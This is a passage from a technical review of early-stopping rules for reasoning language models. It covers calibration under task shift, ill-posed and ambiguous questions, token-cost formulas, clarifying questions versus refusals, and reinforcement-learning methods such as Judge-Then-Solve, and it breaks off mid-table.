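All the calibrated guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Dong and colleagues tested this by certifying policies on one benchmark and using them on another, which gave 44 pairs. The fixed budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 pairs, losing up to 50.8% and 45.0% of all questions, respectively. Most failures occurred when the new task had longer traces. For example, after calibration on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B lost about 22% of MATH-500 questions under either policy.

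Wang and colleagues found that their corrected thresholds stayed within the target when moved between mathematics and science questions. The wide margin from Hoeffding's inequality may have compensated for the change while making the reasoning longer.

Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 pairs. This requires at least 59 labelled questions for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. A provider also has to let the model finish reasoning on a sample of questions, because otherwise nobody can tell which answers the rule has lost.

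### What do these guarantees mean for ill-posed questions?

None of these papers tested questions with a missing premise, a contradiction or ambiguous wording. Wang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues call a question unsolvable when it has a correct answer but the model fails to find it within the full budget. Their results show that a rule can often detect when a model is failing on a hard question, which isn't the same as detecting that the question has no answer.

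The definitions do show how each limit applies to a flawed question. Suppose a model is asked for the original price of Kyle's book but isn't told the discount. It assumes 25%, and would answer $26 however long it reasoned. The table shows whether stopping early at $26 counts against each limit when the answer key correctly marks the question as unanswerable.

| Method | What it limits | Does an early $26 count? |
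|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, consistency probe | The probe's error about whether the answer will change | Hardly, because the answer doesn't change |
| Wang and colleagues, upper threshold | Stopping at a wrong answer | Yes |
| Chen and Li | Submitting a wrong answer | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, commit stream | Reaching the threshold when the signal has no upward drift | No, because a steady answer makes the signal rise |
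| Dong and colleagues | Losing a correct answer | No, because full reasoning is wrong too |

Three of the five limits would therefore allow the invented price. They could even reward it, since stopping early at $26 saves tokens and adds few or no measured errors.

The rules for giving up might help, depending on how the model behaves. If it repeats $26 with growing confidence, neither lower threshold is likely to stop it. If its forced answers alternate between $21.67, $26 and $39 from the start, confidence may stay low enough for the schedule of Wang and colleagues to end the trace. The abstain stream of Lee and colleagues would miss this case, because it gathers evidence only when the stability signal falls, and that signal would stay flat if no answer appeared twice in a row. In the closest actual test, by Xie and colleagues, a rule that stopped on unusually low confidence caught 37% of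 GSM8K questions with a missing quantity.

A model can also stay within an overall limit on wrong answers while getting every ill-posed question wrong. If 40 questions in 1,000 are ill-posed, a 5% limit allows 50 wrong answers. The model could invent answers to all 40 and still meet the limit if it made no more than ten mistakes on the other 960.

Learn then Test can control several error rates at once, so a practitioner could set a separate error limit for ill-posed questions. This would require a labelled sample of ill-posed questions from real users.

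## What is lost when reasoning is cut short?

A stopping rule can make a model miss a correct answer, leave a correct answer with little reasoning behind it, or push unfinished reasoning into the reply. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked ten stopping rules for all three problems. They used five small open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, and eight benchmarks covering mathematics and science, programming, and factual questions.

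The researchers let each model reason to the end and stored the trace. They then applied every rule to the stored trace, and when a rule triggered a stop, they cut the trace there and had the model answer. Using the same traces for every rule prevented a lucky run from favouring one of them. The token counts include trial answers and other checks, but not the tokens used to resend the trace for each check. In tests by Dong and colleagues, counting those tokens could cancel a rule's advantage.

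### Accuracy against tokens saved

Nguyen and colleagues compared the rules with a hindsight oracle. They cut each trace at twelve fixed budgets, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, and the oracle picked the smallest budget that gave a correct answer. The oracle can't be used in practice because it needs the answer key.

Their efficiency score uses 1,000 accuracy targets, which rise from the model's accuracy without reasoning to the oracle's accuracy. Suppose these two accuracies are 40% and 90%, so the halfway target is 65%. If the oracle can answer 65% of all questions correctly using at most 1,000 tokens on each, and a rule needs a limit of 4,000, the rule's efficiency at that target is 0.25. A target that the rule never reaches counts as zero. The score is the average over all the targets, and a score of 1 would mean that the rule needed the same token limit as the oracle at every target.

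The table gives results for gpt-oss-20b. In each cell, accuracy comes first and the efficiency score second.

| Policy | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight oracle | 89.4% | 62.4% | 70.3% |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 38.5% | 53.6% |
| Uncertain phrases | 82.4% / 0.191 | 51.4% / 0.038 | 60.9% / 0.060 |
| DEER (confidence in a trial answer) | 77.3% / 0.381 | 52.8% / 0.074 | 59.4% / 0.095 |
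| EntroCut (low entropy) | 77.3% / 0.380 | 47.8% / 0.098 | 59.5% / 0.096 |
| DTSR-1 (model rates its own reasoning) | 70.4% / 0.281 | 46.4% / 0.141 | 60.0% / 0.086 |
| Thought calibration (hidden states) | 66.1% / 0.216 | 45.8% / 0.104 | 60.2% / 0.119 |

No single rule had the best efficiency score for every model and subject. The rules did worst on programming and factual questions. On programming, no rule scored above 0.15 for four of the five models. Many rules judge a trial answer from its first few tokens, which in a program are usually standard opening lines, so the researchers had to lengthen the trial answers. On factual questions, DEER and EntroCut lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy to about 46%, below the 52.4% it scored without reasoning.

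Wu and colleagues' method, thought calibration, did even worse with Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics and science. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 30.8%, although the researchers testing it had set its risk tolerance to 5%. They had retrained the probe on competition mathematics, so their version may be at fault, or the probe may not have transferred to the other questions. Either way, a provider who took the 5% setting as a limit on lost accuracy would have seen a much larger drop.

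The oracle's lead probably overstates what a real rule could gain. The oracle gets a question right if any of up to twelve attempts is correct, which helps most when there are few possible answers. This also lowers the efficiency scores on factual questions. On these questions, R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 49.4% without reasoning, 54.0% with full reasoning and 73.0% with the oracle. A rule that matched the accuracy of full reasoning with as little reasoning as the oracle would still miss about four fifths of the targets, so it could score only about 0.2.

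A rule can also get a high score while losing many correct answers, if the remaining ones take little computation. For Gemma 4 E4B on mathematics and science, a combination of DEER and EntroCut had the best score (0.406), but its accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 60.4% for full reasoning. A provider should therefore check accuracy before this score.

### Correct answers that are later lost

Stopping too early was the most common reason for failure with most of the rules. But a model can also reach a correct answer and then change it to a wrong one as it keeps reasoning. In a food web question from *Thinking Past the Answer*, a model first answered correctly that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though by its own explanation herring would increase.

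Nguyen and colleagues measured such losses by taking each correct answer that one rule produced and checking the answers that other rules produced later in the same trace. For R1-Qwen3-8B, 1.4% of the later answers were wrong on AIME problems, 17.9% on programming problems and 20.6% on one of the factual benchmarks.

Chance alone could produce much of this. If a model had an 80% chance of answering correctly from every point in a trace, one in five later attempts would fail after a correct answer, even though the extra reasoning made no difference. The researchers therefore also stopped traces at random points, generated eight answers at each, and compared the falls in accuracy with those expected if more reasoning never did harm. They found that further reasoning does spoil some answers, but that the average effect is small. The average fall between an earlier and a later point was 1.2 percentage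 points larger than chance would explain. For gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the excess was 3.6 points.

*Thinking Past the Answer* reports much larger losses, based on single forced answers. Qwen3 solved 58.3% of AIME 2025 problems with full reasoning, but would have solved 91.7% if someone with the answer key had stopped each trace at its first correct answer. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 55.8% and 77.9%. Some of those first correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but the paper argues that guessing is not the main explanation, because in its tests with images, models lost correct answers more often on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, where guessing is easier.

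Stopping once the answer has settled doesn't reliably prevent these losses. In the same image tests, a rule that waited for five unchanged answers cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of questions on which the model lost a correct answer reportedly rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, but that increase is doubtful. Added to the accuracy figures, it would mean that the proportion of questions with a correct answer somewhere in the trace rose from 76.6% to 82.7%. Shortening a trace can't add correct answers to it, so the fall in accuracy is the firmer result.

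### What remains after a forced stop

Some models keep reasoning in the reply after being forced to stop. Nguyen and colleagues searched replies for new reasoning tags and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". After early stops, these appeared in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's replies and about a fifth of Gemma's, but in almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. The counts may be too high, since "actually" also occurs in ordinary replies. When a model keeps reasoning in the reply, stopping early saves fewer tokens than it cuts from the original reasoning, and the user receives unfinished reasoning.

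Early stopping also weakens the justification for correct answers. The researchers had another language model score, from 10 to 100, how well the retained reasoning justified the final answer. They compared four early-stopping rules with full reasoning, using four models and four benchmarks. Among correct answers, the score was lower after early stopping in 63 of the 64 comparisons. With DEER on graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 85.2 to 66.3 for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 93.9 to 90.3 for Qwen3.5-4B.

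Unsurprisingly, a judge finds less support in a shorter text. Full reasoning also has gaps, and 49% of its low-scoring outputs contradicted the model's own final answer. The researchers acknowledge that the scores measure only the visible text, so Kambhampati and colleagues' objection to trusting an answer because of its trace also applies here. The loss matters most to people who must check the answer by reading the reasoning, such as teachers or auditors.

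### Reasoning too little on hard problems

A method that saves tokens on easy questions may do harm on difficult ones. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models and model settings on both. Their easy set has 1,440 questions, such as the length in centimetres of a steel rod that is 1 metre long. A correct answer after x reasoning tokens earns 1 − x/1,000 points, and anything beyond 1,000 tokens earns nothing. The hard set has 550 puzzles and counts only accuracy. If a and b are the scores on the two sets, the overall score is

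2ab / (a + b),

which stays close to the lower of the two.

GPT-4o scored 97.3% on the easy set but only 14.0% on the puzzles, for an overall score of 24.5%. Qwen3-8B used an average of 854 reasoning tokens per easy question and scored 30.5% on the easy set and 40.3% on the puzzles. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 83.1% on the easy set and 64.5% on the puzzles, or 72.7% overall. Only five of the 33 models scored above 50% overall.

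The researchers chose the puzzles from tasks on which a very small reasoning model beat a much larger model that answered directly. The results therefore show how much a model can lose by reasoning too little, but not how often ordinary questions need long reasoning.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried several ways of saving tokens, though not stopping rules like those in the audit. Accuracy on the puzzles fell in four of six combinations of model and training method. One version of Qwen3-8B used 70% fewer tokens on the puzzles, and its accuracy dropped from 40.3% to 29.5%. A router that sent apparently simple questions to the model's direct-answer mode cut tokens on easy questions by about three quarters, but lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the puzzles to 32.5%.

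Adding "Don't overthink" to the prompt did better, cutting the reasoning on easy questions by 26% to 29% for three Qwen3 models while changing accuracy on the puzzles by at most one point. A developer could try this before building anything more complicated.

Long reasoning is expensive even when it is useful. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models made far fewer errors than conventional models on 500 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question.

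### The uncertainty-word test on answerable questions

The test developed by Xie and colleagues did poorly by the audit's standards. It kept accuracy within two points of full reasoning for every model and subject, but saved few tokens.

But the audit's benchmarks contain only answerable questions, which the test is meant to leave alone, so the test should save almost nothing on them. The audit therefore can't confirm or refute the savings that Xie and colleagues reported on flawed questions.

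The audit also simplified the test. Nguyen and colleagues checked the trace every 256 tokens and stopped it when the density of uncertain phrases passed 0.025, instead of calibrating a threshold for each model. Stopping at the first check therefore requires at least seven uncertain phrases. The audit shows that this strict version does little harm on answerable questions, but not whether the calibrated version does. A provider who mainly wants shorter reasoning on ordinary questions would still need a different rule.

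### How many halts are mistakes?

Suppose, as before, that a rule has a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 70%, and that users send 1,000 questions. The table compares two possible shares of ill-posed questions.

| | 10% of questions ill-posed | 1% of questions ill-posed |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-posed questions halted | 70 of 100 | 7 of 10 |
| Well-posed questions halted | 45 of 900 | about 50 of 990 |
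| Share of halts that are correct | 61% | 12% |

The rule is the same in both columns, and only the mix of questions differs. If r is the share of questions that are ill-posed, the share of halts that are correct is

(r × power) / (r × power + (1 − r) × false positive rate).

Under this rule, half of the halts are correct when r is 6.7%. A provider therefore needs to estimate r from real use, not from benchmarks in which half of the questions are flawed by design.

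### Setting the threshold from the costs

Whether 45 mistakes are a fair price for 70 correct halts depends on what each outcome costs. Let q be the probability, judging from the trace so far, that the question is ill-posed. The other quantities are:

- c, the price of a token, and S, the number of tokens saved by halting an ill-posed question.
- A, the cost of an unsupported answer, and u, the chance that the model would give one if it continued.
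- W, the cost of halting a well-posed question, after subtracting the value of any tokens saved.

A correct halt gains cS + uA, assuming that the system then replies appropriately, and a wrong halt loses W. Halting is worthwhile on average when

q(cS + uA) > (1 − q)W, or equivalently q > W / (W + cS + uA).

A costly wrong halt raises the threshold, while expensive tokens and harmful unsupported answers lower it.

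*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.2's output at $14 per million tokens, so a halt that saves 3,000 tokens saves 4.2 cents. Suppose that a wrong halt costs the user 50 cents' worth of time, that an unsupported answer costs $1, and that the model would give such an answer 80% of the time if it continued. A correct halt is then worth $0.042 + $0.80 = $0.842, and halting pays when q, the probability that the halt is correct, is above 0.50 / 1.342, or 37%.

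With these costs, the rule in the table gains about $36 per 1,000 questions if 10% are ill-posed, but loses about $19 if only 1% are. If saving tokens were the only benefit, the rule would lose money in both cases. In the first case, the 70 correct halts would save $2.94 in tokens, while the 45 wrong ones would cost $22.50. At prices like these, the main reason to halt an ill-posed question is to prevent a bad answer.

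The same costs show how strong the evidence must be. Let L be how many times more probable the observed evidence is in a trace for an ill-posed question than in one for a well-posed question. By Bayes' rule, q/(1 − q) = L × r/(1 − r), so halting pays when

L > ((1 − r) / r) × W / (cS + uA).

In the example, L must exceed 5.3 if 10% of questions are ill-posed and 59 if 1% are. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point is likewise worthwhile only if power rises by at least 5.3 points in the first case and 59 in the second, so the rule should be very strict when only 1% of questions are ill-posed. At the renewal test's average rates on MMLU mathematics questions (a false positive rate of 0.75% and a power of 66%), a provider would gain about $2 per 1,000 questions instead of losing $19.

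Serious consequences can reverse this. If an unsupported answer about the dog's dose of prednisone costs $50 on average, L only has to exceed 1.2, even when only 1% of questions are ill-posed, so weak evidence would justify halting to ask for the dog's weight. Xie and colleagues recommend choosing the false positive rate carefully and adding safeguards or human oversight when the stakes are high.

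Unlike calibrating the test, using these formulas requires traces for ill-posed questions, because a provider has to estimate power or L.

On a well-posed question, stopping early gives up the chance that more reasoning would improve the answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) defines λ as the minimum increase in the chance of a correct answer needed to justify one more token. If a correct answer is worth $1 and a million tokens cost $14, λ is 0.000014, so another 1,000 tokens must raise the chance by at least 1.4 percentage points to be justified. By this rule, a model with 60% confidence should continue if it has a promising calculation left and stop if it is only repeating itself, whereas a fixed confidence threshold would treat both cases alike.

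### The cost varies from run to run

The number of tokens saved, S, is hard to predict because a model can reason for very different lengths on the same question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues sent each AIME question six times to GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with identical prompts. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The ratio reached 9.7 for GPT-5 Mini, 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. The five repeat runs took place on different days from the original, so changes by the providers may have contributed to the variation.

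This variation can distort measurements of early stopping. If a researcher compares a stopped run with a separate full run, a twofold difference may come from chance rather than from the stopping rule. The replay method in the audit avoids this. In deployment, however, the user gets only one run, and a rule may stop the model's reasoning on one attempt at a question and let it finish on the next.

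A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. On one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 used about 500 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used more than 11,000. Both answered correctly, but Gemini cost 2.5 times as much even though its tokens were cheaper. Across nine sets of tasks, the model with the lower listed price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites an updated figure of about one in three, from 336 comparisons. A provider choosing a threshold should therefore measure token use on its own questions, running each one several times, instead of relying on listed prices.

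## Should the model answer, ask or decline once it has stopped?

After a stopping rule stops the model's reasoning, the system still has to reply to the user. It can decline, ask for the missing information, answer under a stated assumption, or give one answer for each interpretation of the question.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* gives the example of a request to a film database, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Suppose five of the database's 40 horror films and six of its thrillers cost $20 million, and no film belongs to both genres. The request then has two correct answers, a list of 11 films and a list of 46.

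| Reply | Example | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "The request is unclear, so I can't list the films." | A mistake would do harm, and nobody can supply the missing information |
| Ask | "Does the $20 million budget apply to both genres?" | The user can answer easily, and the readings lead to long or very different answers |
| State an assumption | "Assuming the budget applies to both genres, these 11 films match." | One reading is much likelier, and a mistake is easy to notice and correct |
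| Answer each reading | "If the budget applies to both genres, 11 films match. If it applies only to thrillers, 46 do." | There are few readings, and the answers are short |

Asking also limits the damage when the model stops by mistake. If the question was clear after all, the user can say so and the model can resume, whereas a refusal leaves the user without an answer.

### Putting a price on each reply

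Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, score a conversation as

accuracy − α × (questions asked) − β × (words in the final answer),

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the price of a question and β the price of a word. One of their examples is "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could refer to the men's or the women's team.

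Let p be the probability that the most likely reading is the intended one, and m the number of extra words needed to answer every reading. Assume that a wrong guess scores zero, and that asking or listing always leads to the right answer. Guessing then loses 100(1 − p) points on average compared with a correct short answer, asking loses α, and listing loses βm. The best reply is the one with the smallest loss.

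Suppose that p is 0.7 and that covering both teams takes ten extra words. With α = 20 and β = 0.7, a guess loses 30 points, a question 20 and a list 7, so the model should list both answers. If extra words are more of a burden, perhaps because a driver is listening to the reply, β might be 5. The list then loses 50 points, and the model should ask. If p then rises to 0.9, a guess loses only 10 points and is the best choice. More readings make the list longer without increasing the points lost by asking, which is why *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* suggests asking when there are more than about five.

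Under the formula, declining never scores higher than guessing on accuracy, because a refusal and a wrong guess both score zero. If a wrong answer instead loses D points, declining scores higher when D(1 − p) > 100p, so for p = 0.7, D would have to exceed 233. Asking is still better than declining if the user can answer.

Models handle this trade-off poorly when the prices appear only in the prompt. Gemma 2 9B, a small conventional model, asked a clarifying question in 67% of conversations about ambiguous factual questions and 65% of those about clear ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the price of a question rose, from 24% of cases when questions were free to 50% at the highest price. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the price rose, from 34% to 22%, but still gave several answers in 58% of cases at the highest price per word. A developer may therefore do better to apply the cost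 rule outside the model, although that requires an estimate of p.

### Why ambiguity differs from a missing premise

When a question is missing a premise, no definite answer is justified until someone supplies that premise. An ambiguous question can have several justified answers, but the model first has to identify the possible readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* includes a passage about Silesia, which was ruled in turn by Greater Moravia, Bohemia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire. After a question about Bohemia, the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" The user may mean the state before Bohemia, the one after it or the ruler in the 14th century, and each reading has its own correct answer.

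A model can find these readings only by comparing the question with the passage and the earlier conversation. If a rule stops the trace when the model first writes that the question is unclear, the model may have found only one reading. It could still ask what the user means, but it couldn't give the three answers or ask the user to choose among them.

More reasoning doesn't reliably uncover all the readings of an ambiguous question either. On ambiguous questions about passages, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B found every correct answer 50% of the time, and the conventional version 46%. On ambiguous database requests, the reasoning version did worse, at 12% compared with 18% for the conventional version. The paper reports that reasoning models often got stuck on one reading.

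Results from missing-premise data may therefore say little about ambiguity, for two reasons:

- Those tests count every halt on a flawed question as a success. On an ambiguous question, a halt before the model has found the readings can make the reply worse.
- The phrase list of Xie and colleagues came from unanswerable problems, so it may miss a trace that compares readings with words such as "alternatively" or "could mean".

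Calibration is also harder because ordinary questions are often ambiguous. Annotators had labelled 575 of the 1,000 sampled questions used in *Knowing but Not Showing* as ambiguous, with an average of more than four readings each. Berant and colleagues found some of the readings in the same dataset implausible, so the true share may be lower. Still, a practitioner who treats such questions as well-posed could set the threshold too high, and a rule that halted on all of them would interrupt users on more than half of their questions.

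### How often do reasoning models ask?

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* tests whether models ask for missing information when they aren't given a list of questions to choose from. DeepSeek-R1 created its 1,311 incomplete problems by rewriting problems from two collections of competition mathematics, and people checked a sample. One original problem gives a bicycle's speed as 20 feet per minute and asks for the speed in inches per second. The missing-premise version leaves out the speed, and the missing-goal version leaves out the question.

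The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Plus, o3-mini, Grok-3-mini and Claude 3.7 with reasoning switched on. They gave each model either the problem alone or the problem with an instruction to ask for information if necessary. The table shows the range of asking rates across the five models and both collections.

| Type of problem | Problem alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 19–34% | 44–56% |
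| Missing goal | 3–35% | 35–58% |
| Well-posed | 0–4% | 0–8% |

The instruction roughly doubled the rate for missing premises, but the models still failed to ask about half the time.

Only DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus returned traces that the researchers could read. When these models failed to ask for a missing premise, they tried to fill the gap with assumptions in 74% to 81% of traces and recognised that a question was needed in 19% to 28%. In one trace, the model concluded that "the best approach here is to request more details", but it answered anyway. The judge read only the first ten steps of longer traces, so all these rates may be too low.

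When the goal was missing and the models failed to ask, they invented one in 95% to 98% of traces and recognised the need to ask in at most 5%. These traces were often about as long as those for intact problems. Neither a length limit nor a test for words of uncertainty is likely to catch them.

The paper argues that asking is more efficient than trying to fill the gap, but the saving depends on the prompt. With the instruction, when DeepSeek-R1 asked, its traces on the easier collection were 0.61 times as long as those for intact problems. When it didn't ask, they were 2.11 times as long. Without the instruction, the ratios were 2.35 when it asked and 2.15 when it didn't. A model that asks only after a long search for an answer saves nothing, so a stopping rule could still help.

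### Choosing the right question

A model also has to ask about the right fact. QuestBench tests this with problems that the model could solve if it knew one missing value. Li and colleagues give the model a list of questions and score whether it picks one whose answer would make the problem solvable. In the logic tasks, the model sees rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn" and must decide which fact about Alice to ask for. The planning tasks use stacks of blocks whose starting arrangement is only partly known.

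| Model | School mathematics | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o (conventional) | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |

The logic and planning tasks are not hard for a conventional search program. When it searched ten steps deep, it found the right question in 99.8% of logic cases and 93.9% of planning cases.

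Models that could solve a problem didn't always choose the right question to ask. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of every logic problem, though it may have guessed some answers correctly, since the only options were true and false. In a separate test on planning problems, models could reply "not sure" if information was missing. This was the right reply in 41.8% of cases, but three leading models of the time gave it in less than 5%.

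One exchange can be enough for a model to answer correctly if it provides the right information. *AQuA* (2026) gave two small models a hint identifying the intended meaning of each of 100 highly ambiguous questions about images, and they answered 80% and 73% correctly. However, GPT-5 wrote the hints, so the experiment doesn't show that the models' own questions would have drawn out the same information.

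### Does more reasoning lead to more questions?

Conventional models rarely ask clarifying questions. The ten models tested in *Knowing but Not Showing* often recognised ambiguity when told to look for it, but they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant passages to the prompt made them ask even less often.

Evidence from reasoning models is mixed. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one to three details from each of 419 programming tasks. One ambiguous task, "Output the square of A + B", could mean 49 or 13 when A = 3 and B = 4. The tasks needed an average of 1.65 questions each, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 without reasoning and 0.24 with it. With reasoning, its success rate rose from 48.8% to 50.0% on complete tasks but fell from 38.2% to 34.3% on incomplete ones. This is the study's only comparison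 of the same model with and without reasoning, and the two modes had different output limits.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) reports the opposite for conversations in which one person tells another how to build a structure from blocks. Models appeared to ask more questions, and more relevant ones, when they reasoned, although only one person judged relevance. In QuestBench, o1-preview also chose better questions than GPT-4o, but prompting models to think step by step did not consistently help. Reasoning may therefore help a model find a good question without making it more willing to ask. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

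### What do users prefer?

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to clarifying questions. The 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement.

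| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed response unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants liked the questions and few found them a burden, but they checked the responses less carefully. They were also more likely to accept a flaw in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than elsewhere (43%). For example, the assistant might respect a participant's wish to install a lock themselves but recommend one that arrives after the installation deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems run extra checks on the parts of a response that their questions covered.

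The researchers had screened the clarifying questions for relevance, so the study doesn't measure how users react to needless ones. Responses given after the questions also matched participants' preferences better, which could explain some of the added satisfaction. The study didn't compare asking clarifying questions with refusing or with answering several interpretations.

### The case against frequent questions and refusals

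As with wrong halts, needless clarifying questions can outnumber useful ones when most users' prompts are clear. When instructed to ask, Grok-3-mini asked for clarification on 53% of the harder missing-premise problems and 8.3% of well-posed ones. If 10% of problems lacked a premise, most of its questions would be needless.

Needless questions can also lower accuracy. In tests by Berant and colleagues with simulated users, always asking one clarifying question raised Gemma's accuracy on ambiguous financial questions from 52.3 to 62.7 but lowered it on clear ones from 71.5 to 68.9. Asking every time would raise average accuracy only if more than about 20% of the questions were ambiguous. On general factual questions, the gain was smaller and the loss larger, so the break-even share was about 65%. Neither percentage accounts for the user's time.

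A model that asks more questions doesn't necessarily ask better ones. In the programming tests by Fang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22 questions per task, more than the tasks needed, but many weren't about the deleted details. People often avoid asking as well. In the building conversations that Madge and colleagues studied, builders rarely questioned an ambiguous reference. They usually placed the blocks and then checked with a question such as "like that?". This works when mistakes are easy to undo, though some of the builders' guesses led to extensive revisions.

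Refusals are worse for the user because they provide nothing to work with. Tsvilodub and colleagues argue that models should abstain only in critical cases rather than refuse every underspecified request. In the film example, a refusal would withhold the 11 films that cost $20 million, even though they match the request under both readings.

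## Can models be trained to stop by themselves?

A developer who controls a model's weights can retrain it instead of interrupting its reasoning traces. Shi and colleagues showed that rewarding a model for answering "I don't know" restores many refusals, but such rewards don't reliably shorten its reasoning. Two methods from 2026, Judge-Then-Solve and SURE, also reward the model for ending its trace early.

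Both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same question. The model writes a group of replies, and a program or another model scores them. If r is one reply's score, μ the group's average and σ its standard deviation, the reply's advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and limits how far each update can change the model. Four replies that score 3, 3, 2 and 2 have advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four scored the same, their advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. A model that never abstains therefore can't learn to do so from a reward for abstention alone.

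### Judge-Then-Solve

Gu and colleagues designed Judge-Then-Solve to make models act on the gaps they detect in a question. The model must begin its reasoning trace with a short block in which it lists what the question provides, checks whether anything is missing and concludes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it concludes "unanswerable", it must end the trace at once and explain in its reply what is missing; otherwise it solves the problem as usual.

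In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the task is to find how many slices are left. In the block, the model notes that the question doesn't give the total number of slices, and it abstains.

The model first learns this format from 1,091 examples written by GPT-5.2. GRPO then follows, with eight replies per question and a reward that adds four terms:

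- **Format** is 1 if the reply has the required structure and 0 otherwise.
- **Consistency** is 1 if the model abstains after "unanswerable" or answers after "answerable", and 0 otherwise.
- **Task** is 1 for abstaining on a flawed question or solving a sound one, 0 for any other answer, and −1 for abstaining on a sound question. It counts only if the reply has earned both points above.
- **Length** lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and applies only to failures.

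The length term uses ℓ, which runs from 0 for the shortest failure of the same kind in the batch to 1 for the longest. An answer to a flawed question receives 0.2(0.5 − ℓ), which favours shorter replies. A wrong answer or a refusal on a sound question receives 0.2(ℓ − 0.5), which favours longer ones.

The table gives worked examples for three replies, with made-up values of ℓ. In the sound question, Anna has $16, spends $4, buys two books at the same price and has $2 left, so each book costs $5.

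| Reply | Format | Consistency | Task | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza: "unanswerable", abstains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pizza: "answerable", assumes 12 slices and answers 3 (ℓ = 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.06 | 1.94 |
| Books: "unanswerable", abstains (ℓ = 0.1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

The penalty for refusing a sound question corrects a weakness in the reward used by Shi and colleagues, which could favour refusing a question just because it was hard. Let q again be the probability that the question is unanswerable and p the chance of solving it if it is sound. Leaving out the small length term, abstaining now has the higher expected reward only when

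q − (1 − q) > (1 − q)p, or equivalently q > (1 + p) / (2 + p).

The threshold is 0.66 for problems that the model solves 90% of the time. For problems it solves 10% of the time, the threshold is 0.52, compared with 0.09 under the earlier reward. Abstaining therefore increases the expected reward only if the question is more likely than not to be flawed.

The length term matters more than its limits suggest, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If no reply to a flawed question abstains, and half score 2.05 and half 1.95, the advantages are again 1 and −1, as large as if half the replies had abstained.

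### What Judge-Then-Solve gains and loses

The table compares the method with three alternatives. Plain reinforcement learning rewards the right kind of reply without requiring the opening block. The prompt, by Peng, Ding and colleagues, involves no training.

| Model and method | Abstained, flawed | Abstained after detecting the gap | Tokens, flawed | Answered, sound | Correct when answered | Tokens, sound |
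|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B, original | 18.6% | 41.1% | 2,606 | 100.0% | 91.8% | 1,687 |
| DeepSeek-14B, prompt | 52.7% | 93.3% | 715 | 99.6% | 89.1% | 1,047 |
| DeepSeek-14B, plain training | 52.7% | 81.4% | 1,765 | 99.4% | 90.3% | 1,770 |
| DeepSeek-14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 99.8% | 349 | 92.4% | 86.8% | 845 |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 21.1% | 40.0% | 2,839 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 2,659 |
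| Qwen3-30B, prompt | 65.8% | 90.4% | 960 | 98.8% | 94.0% | 1,440 |
| Qwen3-30B, plain training | 63.6% | 91.7% | 1,200 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 1,694 |
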